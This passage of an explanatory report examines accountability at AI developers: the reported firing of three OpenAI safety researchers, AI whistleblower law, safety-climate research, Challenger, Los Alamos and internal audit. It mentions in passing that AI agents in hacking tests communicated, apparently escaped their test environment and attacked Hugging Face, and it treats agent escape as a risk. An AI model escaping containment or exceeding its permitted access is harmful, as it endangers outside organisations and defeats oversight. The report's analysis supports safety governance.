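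Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote a proposal against such designs. Balesni sent it to colleagues and helped write a similar one. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang signed a public letter calling for slower AI development.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete themselves. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

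None of this seems to be in dispute, but there is disagreement about what the researchers did wrong, if anything. In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces, OpenAI said it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with one outside evaluation group. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as finding a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI did not say in any of these statements what the information was, who received it or when.

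All three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. OpenAI's statement doesn't accuse them of being the source of The Information's article, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. OpenAI may have information that would justify the dismissals, but it hasn't made any public.

### Three different accusations

OpenAI has mostly spoken about the researchers together, but by their own accounts it accused them of different things.

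Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, as he points out in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), so OpenAI can't have objected to the contact itself, but it might have objected to what he said or which channel he used. He wrote to Greenblatt, who was working on METR's investigation, on both Signal and OpenAI's Slack. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the firings.

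Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages. Korbak calls the setting basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If so, an investigator could infer very little from it, because a careful employee and a leaker would both have switched it on. But the setting also deletes records, and because Korbak was helping with an incident investigation, someone might later have needed to check who told whom what. OpenAI could reasonably have required him to keep everything on Slack, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

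Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property. He had shared his proposal with Greenblatt, but says he first got OpenAI's authorisation to discuss it with him and removed company secrets. In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers say he kept his managers informed throughout. Leaving a secret in by accident would have been a mistake, while knowingly sharing more than OpenAI had authorised would have been a violation. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it believes he did either.

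Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, a matter that has little to do with outside researchers. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and nearly a year earlier she had asked IT staff to remove that access, but they didn't. Her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own, and in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

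If that is the whole story, Wang made a slip that the IT department's failure had made likely, and then reported it. Dismissing her would be a clear example of what a just culture is supposed to prevent. But "repeatedly" doesn't fit a single mistaken email, and nobody has publicly explained the difference. OpenAI's spokeswoman made the charge harder to understand by saying the company had no problem with the access itself. Wang says she didn't share the email's contents, so OpenAI must either dispute that or have some other complaint about her.

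### Whether the process was fair

Employment in California is generally at will, so an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. A dismissal can therefore be lawful but unfair. A fair process would normally include a clear rule, notice of the charge, a chance to answer it, a proportionate sanction, an independent decision-maker, and equal treatment of people who did similar things.

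OpenAI calls its policies clear. In their letter, the researchers say the company was still developing internal policies while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Both claims could be true, because OpenAI could have had a clear ban on sharing model designs but unclear rules for talking to invited investigators. It also matters whether OpenAI had told staff not to use Signal or had merely never approved it.

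The researchers' complaint about notice is stronger. They say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled, and Korbak says he got no details of what he had allegedly said or when. OpenAI's statement of 9 October doesn't contradict this. The company has good reasons not to publish such details, including its former employees' privacy and the risk of revealing the same secrets again, but these don't prevent it from telling the researchers privately, since they already know whatever they allegedly passed on.

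The meetings in September gave the researchers some chance to defend themselves. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. If OpenAI dismissed the researchers for a different reason, they may never have had a chance to respond to it.

Whether dismissal was proportionate depends on the missing facts. Passing Astra's design to an outsider would justify dismissal at most companies, whereas using the wrong app for authorised work would normally deserve a warning. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, so it presumably considers these violations worse than that.

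OpenAI's own security team investigated, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly who made the final decision. Korbak had argued internally that METR needed more access, and Balesni wanted limits on the kinds of model OpenAI could build. If the leaders they disagreed with also decided to dismiss them, the decision could still have been correct, but outsiders would have less reason to trust it. OpenAI's board could address this fairly easily by asking someone outside management to read the evidence, hear the three researchers, and state publicly whether the dismissals were justified, without revealing secrets.

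### Equal treatment and the missed warnings

The most direct test of equal treatment is to compare the dismissals with how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things, which only OpenAI can do. If dozens of its staff used disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs, dismissing two people partly for that looks arbitrary.

The dismissals can also be compared with OpenAI's treatment of the people who let its hacking tests continue, or restarted them, before the attack on Hugging Face. Press coverage of the dismissals doesn't mention any discipline over those decisions, and OpenAI named no employees when it described them. Some of those involved may still have been disciplined, because OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. Fairness wouldn't require OpenAI to punish the on-call staff, who seem to have made an honest mistake.

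Executives who received a warning and rejected it are harder to excuse. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October about the dismissals and OpenAI's security incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports the letter's claim, attributed to The New York Times, that two employees had warned executives months before the attack. The employees reportedly said OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's statement that its leaders didn't know about the agents' messages could still be true, because this warning was about monitoring in general. But if the letter is right, some executives knew about a serious weakness and chose speed. Like Uber's managers, they may not have broken any rule, in which case a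 company that disciplines people only for breaking rules would not discipline them.

The lawmakers also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They requested answers by 13 November but, as members of the minority party, could not force OpenAI to respond. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains that Democrats will control both chambers and have subpoena power when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

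### Fear and trust

Wang wrote on X that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next, "without being told why". Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Neither Wang nor Korbak is a neutral witness, and what frightened employees tell a friend who has just lost his job may not reflect how staff in general feel. But the fear they describe would be reasonable even if OpenAI had not retaliated.

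Suppose a researcher at OpenAI thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that her former colleagues did something seriously wrong. That leaves a 20 per cent chance that OpenAI dismissed them for the kind of conversation she has with METR every week. Since she doesn't know what they did, she can only be sure of not doing the same by having fewer of those conversations. In terms of the disclosure inequality, a vague charge raises the penalty she expects for speaking up. A precise charge would mostly deter people who were doing the same thing as the person dismissed.

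OpenAI replies that it can't do its work without "a high degree of trust". This argument is stronger than its critics tend to allow. Safety researchers can't assess a new model design without seeing it. If executives expect whatever they show safety staff to reach the press, they will show them less, and may be even warier of outside assessors. Dismissing someone who really had leaked a design could therefore protect everyone else's access. But OpenAI's employees also have to trust the company. A former OpenAI employee, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, pointed out that embedded evaluators can only work if safety researchers have clear lines of trust with both executives and evaluators.

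The researchers also worried in their letter that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with outside auditors, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. OpenAI has not ended that work, and in November it announced agreements with four outside groups. It is unclear whether employees will speak frankly to those groups. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help regardless of who is right about the dismissals.

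### Aschenbrenner, Kim and the problem of mixed motives

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation after it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In an interview summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had also written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from espionage, especially by China. He sent the memo to the board after a major security incident, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning". His account contradicts OpenAI's October 2026 statement that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

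If Aschenbrenner is right, his dismissal could have been retaliation even if sharing the document broke a rule, because OpenAI would only have given him a warning if he hadn't written to the board. To detect retaliation, an investigator therefore has to ask what the company would have done to someone who committed the same breach but had never raised a concern. In the 2026 case, that might mean asking whether OpenAI would have dismissed an engineer for using disappearing messages with a supplier. Aschenbrenner's case is easier to assess than the newer ones in one respect, because he says OpenAI told him exactly which act led to his dismissal.

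Suspicious timing is weak evidence that a safety executive was dismissed for raising concerns. Raising concerns is a large part of the job, so almost any dismissal will come soon after an objection to something. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns had nothing to do with it. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

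Devin Kim has sued xAI, alleging that it fired him for questioning Grok's safety. The OpenAI researchers have argued their case mainly through a letter and posts on X, which OpenAI doesn't have to answer in detail. Kim's lawsuit could force xAI to hand over evidence, so it has a better chance of establishing why he was fired, unless the case settles first.

### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues explain that these laws were little use to the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter in 2024, because the dangers they feared weren't illegal. Contracts can also keep people quiet. One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press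 coverage.

California's SB 53 now protects some disclosures about AI risks even when no law has been broken. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would cover more people. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains the bill's scope, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* describes who could receive a disclosure.

| | SB 53 (California law) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) |
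| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies |
| What the disclosure must concern | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers | A security vulnerability, a violation of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
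| Who may receive it | The attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own boss |

Under both, the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the information fits the description. However, SB 53 counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

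SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Aschenbrenner's account raises a similar question about why he was dismissed, and SB 53 requires the developer, which has most of the evidence, to answer it.

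Korbak probably counts as a covered employee, because his job included work on a serious incident. Wang's position is less clear. SB 53 protects an employee who takes evidence of a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects her if she takes it to METR, Redwood or a journalist. Balesni's conversations with a board member and a senior executive might qualify as internal disclosures, but only if he described a specific and substantial danger rather than a general worry about where AI design was heading.

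There is a case for leaving out private groups, since a legal right to give them trade secrets would be easy to abuse, and a company could do little to recover a secret once it had spread. However, METR's staff may understand a technical warning much better than a government lawyer would. A developer can solve this itself by giving staff written permission to discuss particular subjects with a particular assessor. Such permission would also have prevented much of the argument about Korbak and Balesni.

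The federal bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, he argued that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI employees from approaching the government. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, where it remained in June 2026, according to Legisletter's tracker. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

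## Does lax management explain individual misconduct? The research evidence

When an employee breaks a safety rule, people who defend her often blame her managers. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Breaches are more common under some working conditions than others.
2. Managers control those conditions.
3. Managers could have foreseen that the conditions would lead to breaches.
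4. Managers therefore share responsibility for the breaches.

The premises roughly match the conditions that Porter and colleagues set for attributing an outcome to someone, but they aren't quite enough to justify blame. Every deadline probably leads to some corner-cutting, and a company without deadlines might never finish anything. Critics therefore also have to show that the managers took less care than they should have.

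### Whether breaches vary with working conditions

Psychologists usually study this by asking staff about "safety climate", meaning how they perceive their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. A meta-analysis pools many such studies to estimate how closely safety climate is related to behaviour or injuries.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) compared personal and situational influences. Safe behaviour, which includes following procedures, was most strongly related to workers' safety knowledge and motivation, and almost as strongly to safety climate. Accidents and injuries were most strongly related to a work group's shared safety climate. The results for behaviour don't show that individuals alone are to blame, because managers train staff and decide what to reward, so knowledge and motivation partly depend on management too.

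Beus, Payne and colleagues (*Safety Climate and Injuries*, 2010) separated studies that measured safety climate before the injuries from studies that measured it afterwards. A negative correlation means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries.

| Relationship | Results pooled | Combined sample | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A group's climate and its later injuries | 11 | 448 | −0.24 |
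| Injuries and the group's later climate | 10 | 251 | −0.29 |
| Injuries and an individual's later view of the climate | 32 | 16,011 | −0.16 |

These estimates are rough. The average correlation between climate and later injuries, before correction for measurement error, has a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.37 to −0.07. The relationship also seems to vary widely between workplaces, and in some, climate may make no difference. Beus and colleagues also cite a government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of American workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. If that fear is greatest where the climate is worst, the true relationship is stronger than the recorded one.

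He et al. (2019), in *How it safety climate formed*, called climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes. But they were citing earlier meta-analyses, including both of these, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Injuries are also a poor measure of deliberate rule-breaking, since many result from honest errors. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled research on unethical choices at work, which are closer to misconduct. It examined characteristics of the person (the "apple"), the moral issue (the "case") and the organisation (the "barrel"), and concluded that unethical choices have several causes at once. Several of these factors predicted people's behaviour better than they predicted people's stated intentions. The paper suggests that people sometimes act on an "ethical impulse" instead of calculating. If so, an engineer could sincerely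 promise to run every test and still skip one late at night before a launch.

These findings may not transfer fully to safety rules. Someone who pads an expense claim gains personally, whereas HSE attributes most safety violations to wanting to get the job done. But neither line of research supports explaining breaches by character alone.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance, which is how much of the variation in one thing can be predicted from another. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 9 per cent of variance, and the 0.24 for climate and later injuries corresponds to about 6 per cent. These percentages do not show how responsibility divides between management and employees, because the remaining variance also includes luck, faulty equipment, measurement error, and any management decisions that the questionnaire missed.

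Suppose that half of 200 teams, 100 well managed and 100 badly managed, commit a serious breach within a year. If the correlation between bad management and breaches is 0.3, 65 of the badly managed teams and 35 of the well-managed ones would commit a breach. The badly managed teams would be nearly twice as likely to do so, even though management quality accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance.

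If bad management caused the whole difference, about 30 of the 65 badly managed teams would have had no breach under better managers, and the other 35 would have had one anyway. An investigator can't tell from the correlation which teams are which. To find out whether a particular employee would have broken the rule anyway, the investigator needs evidence about her, such as whether she broke the same rule under a better manager.

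A cause that affects every company equally may also not show up in a correlation. If every AI developer set equally harsh deadlines, comparing the companies would show no relationship between deadlines and breaches, even if the deadlines caused most of the breaches. Managers may therefore be at fault even if the correlation is weak, and a strong correlation is not enough to excuse an employee.

### How much managers control

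Managers set deadlines and budgets, but they have less control over what their staff believe and expect of one another. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that a safety culture is "not an instrument to be deployed". They repeat the scholar Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers often treat culture like an operating system that someone can install. Kroll and colleagues think that culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the decision stands depends on the organisation having already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

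In experiments where researchers assign someone to argue against a group's plan, the criticism has limited effect if the others see it as a formality. An AI company could therefore be no safer after hiring a sceptic if it gives her no access to test results and no influence over launches.

Leaders can't clear themselves by pointing to a culture programme, but it is also unfair to blame a leader for every bad habit in a company she took over last month. Leaders can still decide how many people work on safety, who can stop a launch, and whether someone who stops one is promoted or sidelined. When Beus and colleagues compared different aspects of safety climate, perceived management commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries. This measures what staff believe about their managers, but managers influence that belief more than anyone else does.

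Software companies already have one way to commit their leaders in advance. In site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running, leaders agree on an "error budget", which limits how much failure they will tolerate. Once a service exceeds the limit, the company can delay new features until it is reliable again. Leaders often keep the power to override this, but Kroll and colleagues explain that overrides are deliberately burdensome and require a review afterwards. They point out that error budgets work partly because outages are bad for business. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they think outside forces such as regulation must hold leaders to their commitments.

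Control over working conditions varies with rank. A chief executive can adopt an error budget for dangerous tests, but a team supervisor can't. The supervisor can still report that the team has no time to follow the rules, and is responsible for failing to report it.

### Whether managers could have foreseen the effect

Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the hazards behind many famous disasters beforehand, but that social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. At Silicon Valley Bank, one of their examples, the risk department ran a stress test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run by depositors destroyed it. This is strong evidence of foresight because the people who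 changed the model had seen the test result long before the collapse.

In other cases, "known beforehand" only means that somebody in the organisation knew. At OpenAI, the on-call staff knew about the agents' messages three weeks before the company's leaders apparently did. Whether a manager could have foreseen an accident therefore depends on what information reached him, or would have reached him if he had asked.

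Thompson's test for executives requires only that they foresee breaches of some kind, which takes less information than predicting a specific one. An executive who halves the time for testing may not know which test staff will skip, but should expect them to skip one.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets in cold weather. The evening before, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching in such cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers then overruled their engineers.

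When the sociologist Diane Vaughan began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she suspected that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, but she concluded that they had not. After early flights, engineers found damage to the O-rings that the design was not supposed to allow. They investigated, judged the risk acceptable, and recorded that judgement through the official procedure. The shuttle flew again and returned safely. When more damage appeared, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. After several rounds of this, people at NASA accepted as normal a problem that would probably have alarmed them at the beginning.

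Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, but the "deviance" is visible mainly to outsiders. The staff were following the rules as NASA's local norms defined them. She argues that they made a mistake rather than committed a violation, and that pressure to launch affected them mostly by shaping what everyone considered normal.

Safe flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The space shuttle completed 24 flights safely before Challenger was lost on the 25th. With a hypothetical 4 per cent chance of disaster on each flight, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would still be about 38 per cent (0.96^24). Similarly, an AI developer whose agents have stayed inside their test environment 24 times has only weak evidence that they will keep doing so.

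Vaughan's study supports the claim that working conditions lead to breaches, but it makes managers, as well as engineers, harder to blame. If the managers had absorbed the same norms as the engineers, they may not have been able to see the danger either.

The main difficulty for this defence is that, as Kroll and colleagues note, a few engineers had repeatedly warned managers about the cold before the launch, so the managers didn't have to see past NASA's norms by themselves. In Vaughan's account, the managers rejected the warning because the engineers' evidence looked weak by NASA's usual technical standards. But they could still have asked for proof that the launch was safe instead of proof that it was dangerous. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule shifts the burden of proof in a similar way.

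### Objections to blaming the culture

Explanations that appeal to culture can be circular. An investigator may infer from an accident that a company's culture was bad, then blame the accident on that culture. Beus and colleagues identify a version of this problem in the research, where many studies asked staff about safety climate only after the injuries had happened. Someone who has just seen a colleague injured may well rate their employer lower.

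In their data, injuries predicted later climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries, but the margins of error overlap. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite. Either way, climate measured in advance predicts injuries, so the research as a whole isn't circular.

That doesn't help explain a single accident. To show that a particular company had a bad culture, an investigator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the accident, such as last year's staff survey, a refused request for safety staff, or earlier breaches, like xAI's first unauthorised prompt change. An outside rating of the developer's risk culture would also help if it predated the accident.

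Hindsight can also make a warning look more obvious than it was. Suppose an AI company's security team receives 500 warnings a year, and five of them are followed by serious incidents. The manager sees each warning among hundreds that look much the same, while investigators look back at the one that preceded an incident and wonder how anyone could have ignored it. A fairer test would be to give experienced people from other companies a sample of the warnings, without revealing what happened next, and ask which ones they would have acted on. If most of them pick the one the manager ignored, he has little excuse. He may have little excuse even if they don't, because a 1 in 100 chance of serious harm can justify a quick check.

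People who blame the individual often point out that most colleagues in the same culture followed the rules. Suppose 1,000 engineers work to a reasonable schedule and 20 of them skip a required test, while 60 out of 1,000 similar engineers on a rushed schedule skip it. In the rushed group, 94 per cent complied, but the schedule still tripled the number of skipped tests. (The correlation between schedule and skipping would be only about 0.1, or 1 per cent of variance, because so few people in either group skip the test.)

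The fact that most colleagues complied therefore doesn't clear managers. It does count against the engineers who skipped the test, because it suggests that they could have run it, but only if their colleagues faced the same pressure. For example, an operator who works alone at night is not in the same position as one who works beside a colleague during the day.

### Los Alamos in 2004: blame for a loss that never happened

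On 7 July 2004, an inventory at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found that two classified computer disks were missing. Eight days later, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham alleged "widespread disregard of security procedures by laboratory employees" (US Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs McSlarrow to Take Personal Charge of Security Inquiry*, 2004). The laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, halted classified work. After a laser injured a student's eye, he halted almost all other work too. The physicist Brad Lee Holian noted that the preliminary investigations had only just begun (*Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?*, 2004).

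Nanos gave two different explanations. Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) reported that he blamed a few employees for flouting the rules and warned of "cowboys at Los Alamos who think that the rules don't apply to them". But Rankin's *Los Alamos science on hold* reported that Nanos saw the root cause as an institution-wide failure to follow procedures. A spokesman told Physics Today that the laboratory had acted swiftly because it saw the incident as wilful disregard of rules, but had seen earlier lapses as unintentional. By August, ISHN's *Los Alamos safety culture lacks accountability* (2004) was repeating a newspaper's claim that the problems came from a workplace culture that "took root years ago".

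The laboratory suspended about 20 people. In September, *Los Alamos Workers Axed* (2004) reported that five had been forced out after the scandals over the disks and unsafe practices, while officials were still searching for the disks. In January 2005 the Energy Department concluded that the disks had never existed, and the FBI agreed. Staff had recorded bar codes for two disks that nobody had created, according to AP's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005).

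The supposed violation was therefore an inventory error, and both of Nanos's explanations for the disappearance were wrong. But the inquiry did find real problems. AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks behind Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005) reported that the government cut the fee of the University of California, which ran the laboratory, by $5.8 million over security lapses, and that the official in charge said he was even more concerned about safety weaknesses. Another official defended the episode by saying the search had "found other people not doing their jobs".

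That is a weak defence, because such an intense search would probably find breaches at any large laboratory. Critics needed a comparison to show that Los Alamos had an unusually bad culture. Holian compared its safety record with those of other Energy Department laboratories, according to Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management*. A letter in Physics Today's *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* replied that the record was "not good enough", and that people can present safety statistics to support almost any message.

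Keinigs, who had worked in one division of the laboratory for 21 years, argued that security incidents among more than 7,000 employees did not prove the laboratory had a bad culture. He was right, but the careful colleagues he described are not proof of a good culture either.

Nanos could have stopped the work without blaming anyone. If nobody can find two classified disks, it makes sense to stop using such disks until someone has counted them. Similarly, an AI developer whose agents seem to have escaped from a test should pause the test immediately, but it shouldn't accuse the staff or their culture until it has established what happened. Nanos had also run the laboratory since January 2003, so if it did have a "cowboy culture", he was partly responsible.

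### Explaining misconduct without excusing it

Working conditions can explain a breach by making it likely, but they excuse it only if the person couldn't reasonably have been expected to do better. That is true only if the conditions took away her reasonable alternatives, affected what she could reasonably believe, or made an unintended slip hard to avoid.

| Why an engineer left out a required test | Does it excuse her? |
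| --- | --- |
| She wanted a bonus for finishing early | No, because she could have run the test and lost the bonus |
| The test takes three days, she had two, and her manager refused to move the date | Partly, because she could still have told someone more senior |
| She was new, and senior colleagues had taught her that the test was optional | Mostly, because she had good reason to believe them |
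| After an 18-hour shift, she ran the test on the wrong model | Mostly, if her manager had ordered the shift |

All four explanations could be equally true, and a statistical study might count all of them as effects of management.

The distinction between explaining misconduct and excusing it also applies to managers. Competition may explain why an executive set an impossible date, and investors' demands may explain why he worried about competition. If every explanation were an excuse, no one from the engineer to the executive would be responsible. Holding managers responsible therefore requires accepting that pressure doesn't automatically excuse the people under it, including the engineer.

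### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

Kroll and colleagues argue that what other industries have learned about safety also applies to AI. They see the same hazards in AI companies, such as constant rush, hostility to bad news, and safety reviewers who can't veto a launch. Their argument is persuasive about how staff respond to managers. Beus and colleagues describe a theory in which climate affects behaviour because workers learn what their employer rewards and punishes. There is no obvious reason why software engineers would learn this differently from factory workers.

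The effect sizes are harder to apply to AI development. Most injury research concerns harm to the workers themselves, who have an obvious reason to be careful. An AI engineer who skips a test mostly endangers strangers, so what her managers reward could matter more than it does in a factory, though this is only a guess. She may also never find out whether skipping the test did harm, which would make it easier for her team to start treating skipped tests as normal.

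Safety climate surveys may also go out of date faster at AI companies. Beus and colleagues found that climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. One possible reason is that new technology, reorganisations and changes of leadership alter the climate after staff answer the survey, and all three are common at AI developers.

AI developers could produce better evidence. A company could survey each team's safety climate, then count how often the team skipped a required test, bypassed a review or disabled a monitor over the next three months. Software can record many of these breaches automatically, so the count would depend less on whether staff were too afraid to report them. Comparing teams within one company would miss any pressure that affected all of them equally, so several companies would need to pool their results.

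## Proposed company structures: named roles, internal audit and outside auditors

Uber's head of operations was responsible for getting the company's test cars on to the road and also had the duties of a safety manager. Many companies in finance and aviation try to avoid this conflict by giving the two jobs to different people and having someone else check both. They usually follow the "three lines of defence" model, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts for AI companies.

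### The three lines at an AI developer

The people who build and sell a product form the first line. They own the risks it creates, which means they have to identify, reduce and report on them. At a research laboratory, Schuett would give the lowest level of ownership to the lead researcher on each project and the highest to a single executive, such as the chief technology officer. He advises against splitting the highest level between executives because that dilutes responsibility.

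A risk team forms the second line, usually together with legal and compliance staff. It supplies expertise that the risk owners lack and also monitors and challenges them, though it is still part of management.

In corporate governance, internal audit is the third line, a unit independent of senior management that reports directly to the board. It mainly checks whether the risk owners and the risk team are doing their jobs. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that boards need this because outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how large the risks are.

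### A missed test, line by line

In the hypothetical case of the engineer who skipped a three-day test to meet a Friday release, the three lines model would have given more people a duty to act.

| | Before the release | After the breach comes to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk owners | The research lead confirms that the test is complete, or tells the executive that Friday is impossible | Explain why they released the model anyway |
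| Risk team | Asks for the test results and objects if there are none | Explains whether it asked, and whether anyone overruled it |
| Internal audit | Takes no part in approving the release | Finds out why both checks failed and whether they had failed before, then tells the board |

The risk team may not be able to block the release, because its duty to challenge doesn't include a veto. But if it objects to the missing test and the executive goes ahead, the executive has knowingly decided to release without the test and can be asked to defend that decision.

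Internal audit would probably discover a skipped test much later, if at all. Suppose the company makes 20 releases a year and the auditors examine five at random. If staff skipped the test on one release, the auditors would have a 25 per cent chance of picking it. If staff skipped the test on four, the auditors would have a 72 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. Sampling is therefore better suited to catching repeated lapses than a single one. Repeated lapses are also more likely to be the executive's fault, since they suggest that the deadlines are too short. The auditors can tell the board this without going through the executive.

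These structures could become box-ticking exercises. Schuett takes this risk seriously because a pause is so expensive that staff have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. He suggests that auditors attend meetings and interview staff as well as reading documents. They could also compare the checklist with the computer logs to see whether anyone had run the test. Better still, they could submit a checklist with a blank line and see whether the release system accepts it. In the invented case, that would have exposed the faulty checklist before anyone skipped a test.

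### Whether more checkers means less care

Critics of the three lines model complain that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", a remark Schuett quotes from earlier research. This can happen even if everyone is competent. Suppose an engineer working alone misses one required test in ten. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of her omissions would cut that to one in 50. But if she relaxes because someone is checking, she might miss one in five, and if the reviewer trusts her, he might catch only half of those. One test in ten would then be missed, the same rate as without a reviewer.

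Giving the two people different tasks helps. If the engineer has to run the test and the reviewer has to read its output, neither can assume that the other has done both. The reviewer's failure doesn't reduce the engineer's responsibility, for the same reason that her manager's silence didn't.

A risk team can also give way to the people it is supposed to challenge, as Silicon Valley Bank's may have done after its stress test. Critics cited by Schuett say that risk teams are often too close to the people seeking profits, and often lack the skills to argue with them. The shortage of skills could be worse at AI developers, where the people best able to judge a test of a model's hacking ability may well be the ones who built the model.

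There is little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. One study, based on a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. That study was small and measured perceptions, so the case for using the model at AI companies rests mostly on its plausibility.

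Cost is another objection. Suppose internal audit costs a developer $10 million a year, and an escape by its agents would do $1 billion of damage, mostly to other organisations. For society, the audit is worth paying for if it lowers the yearly chance of an escape by more than one percentage point. It looks like a worse bargain to the developer, which pays the full cost but suffers only part of the damage. This is a reason to expect developers to do too little auditing where it is voluntary.

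### Pay and promotion

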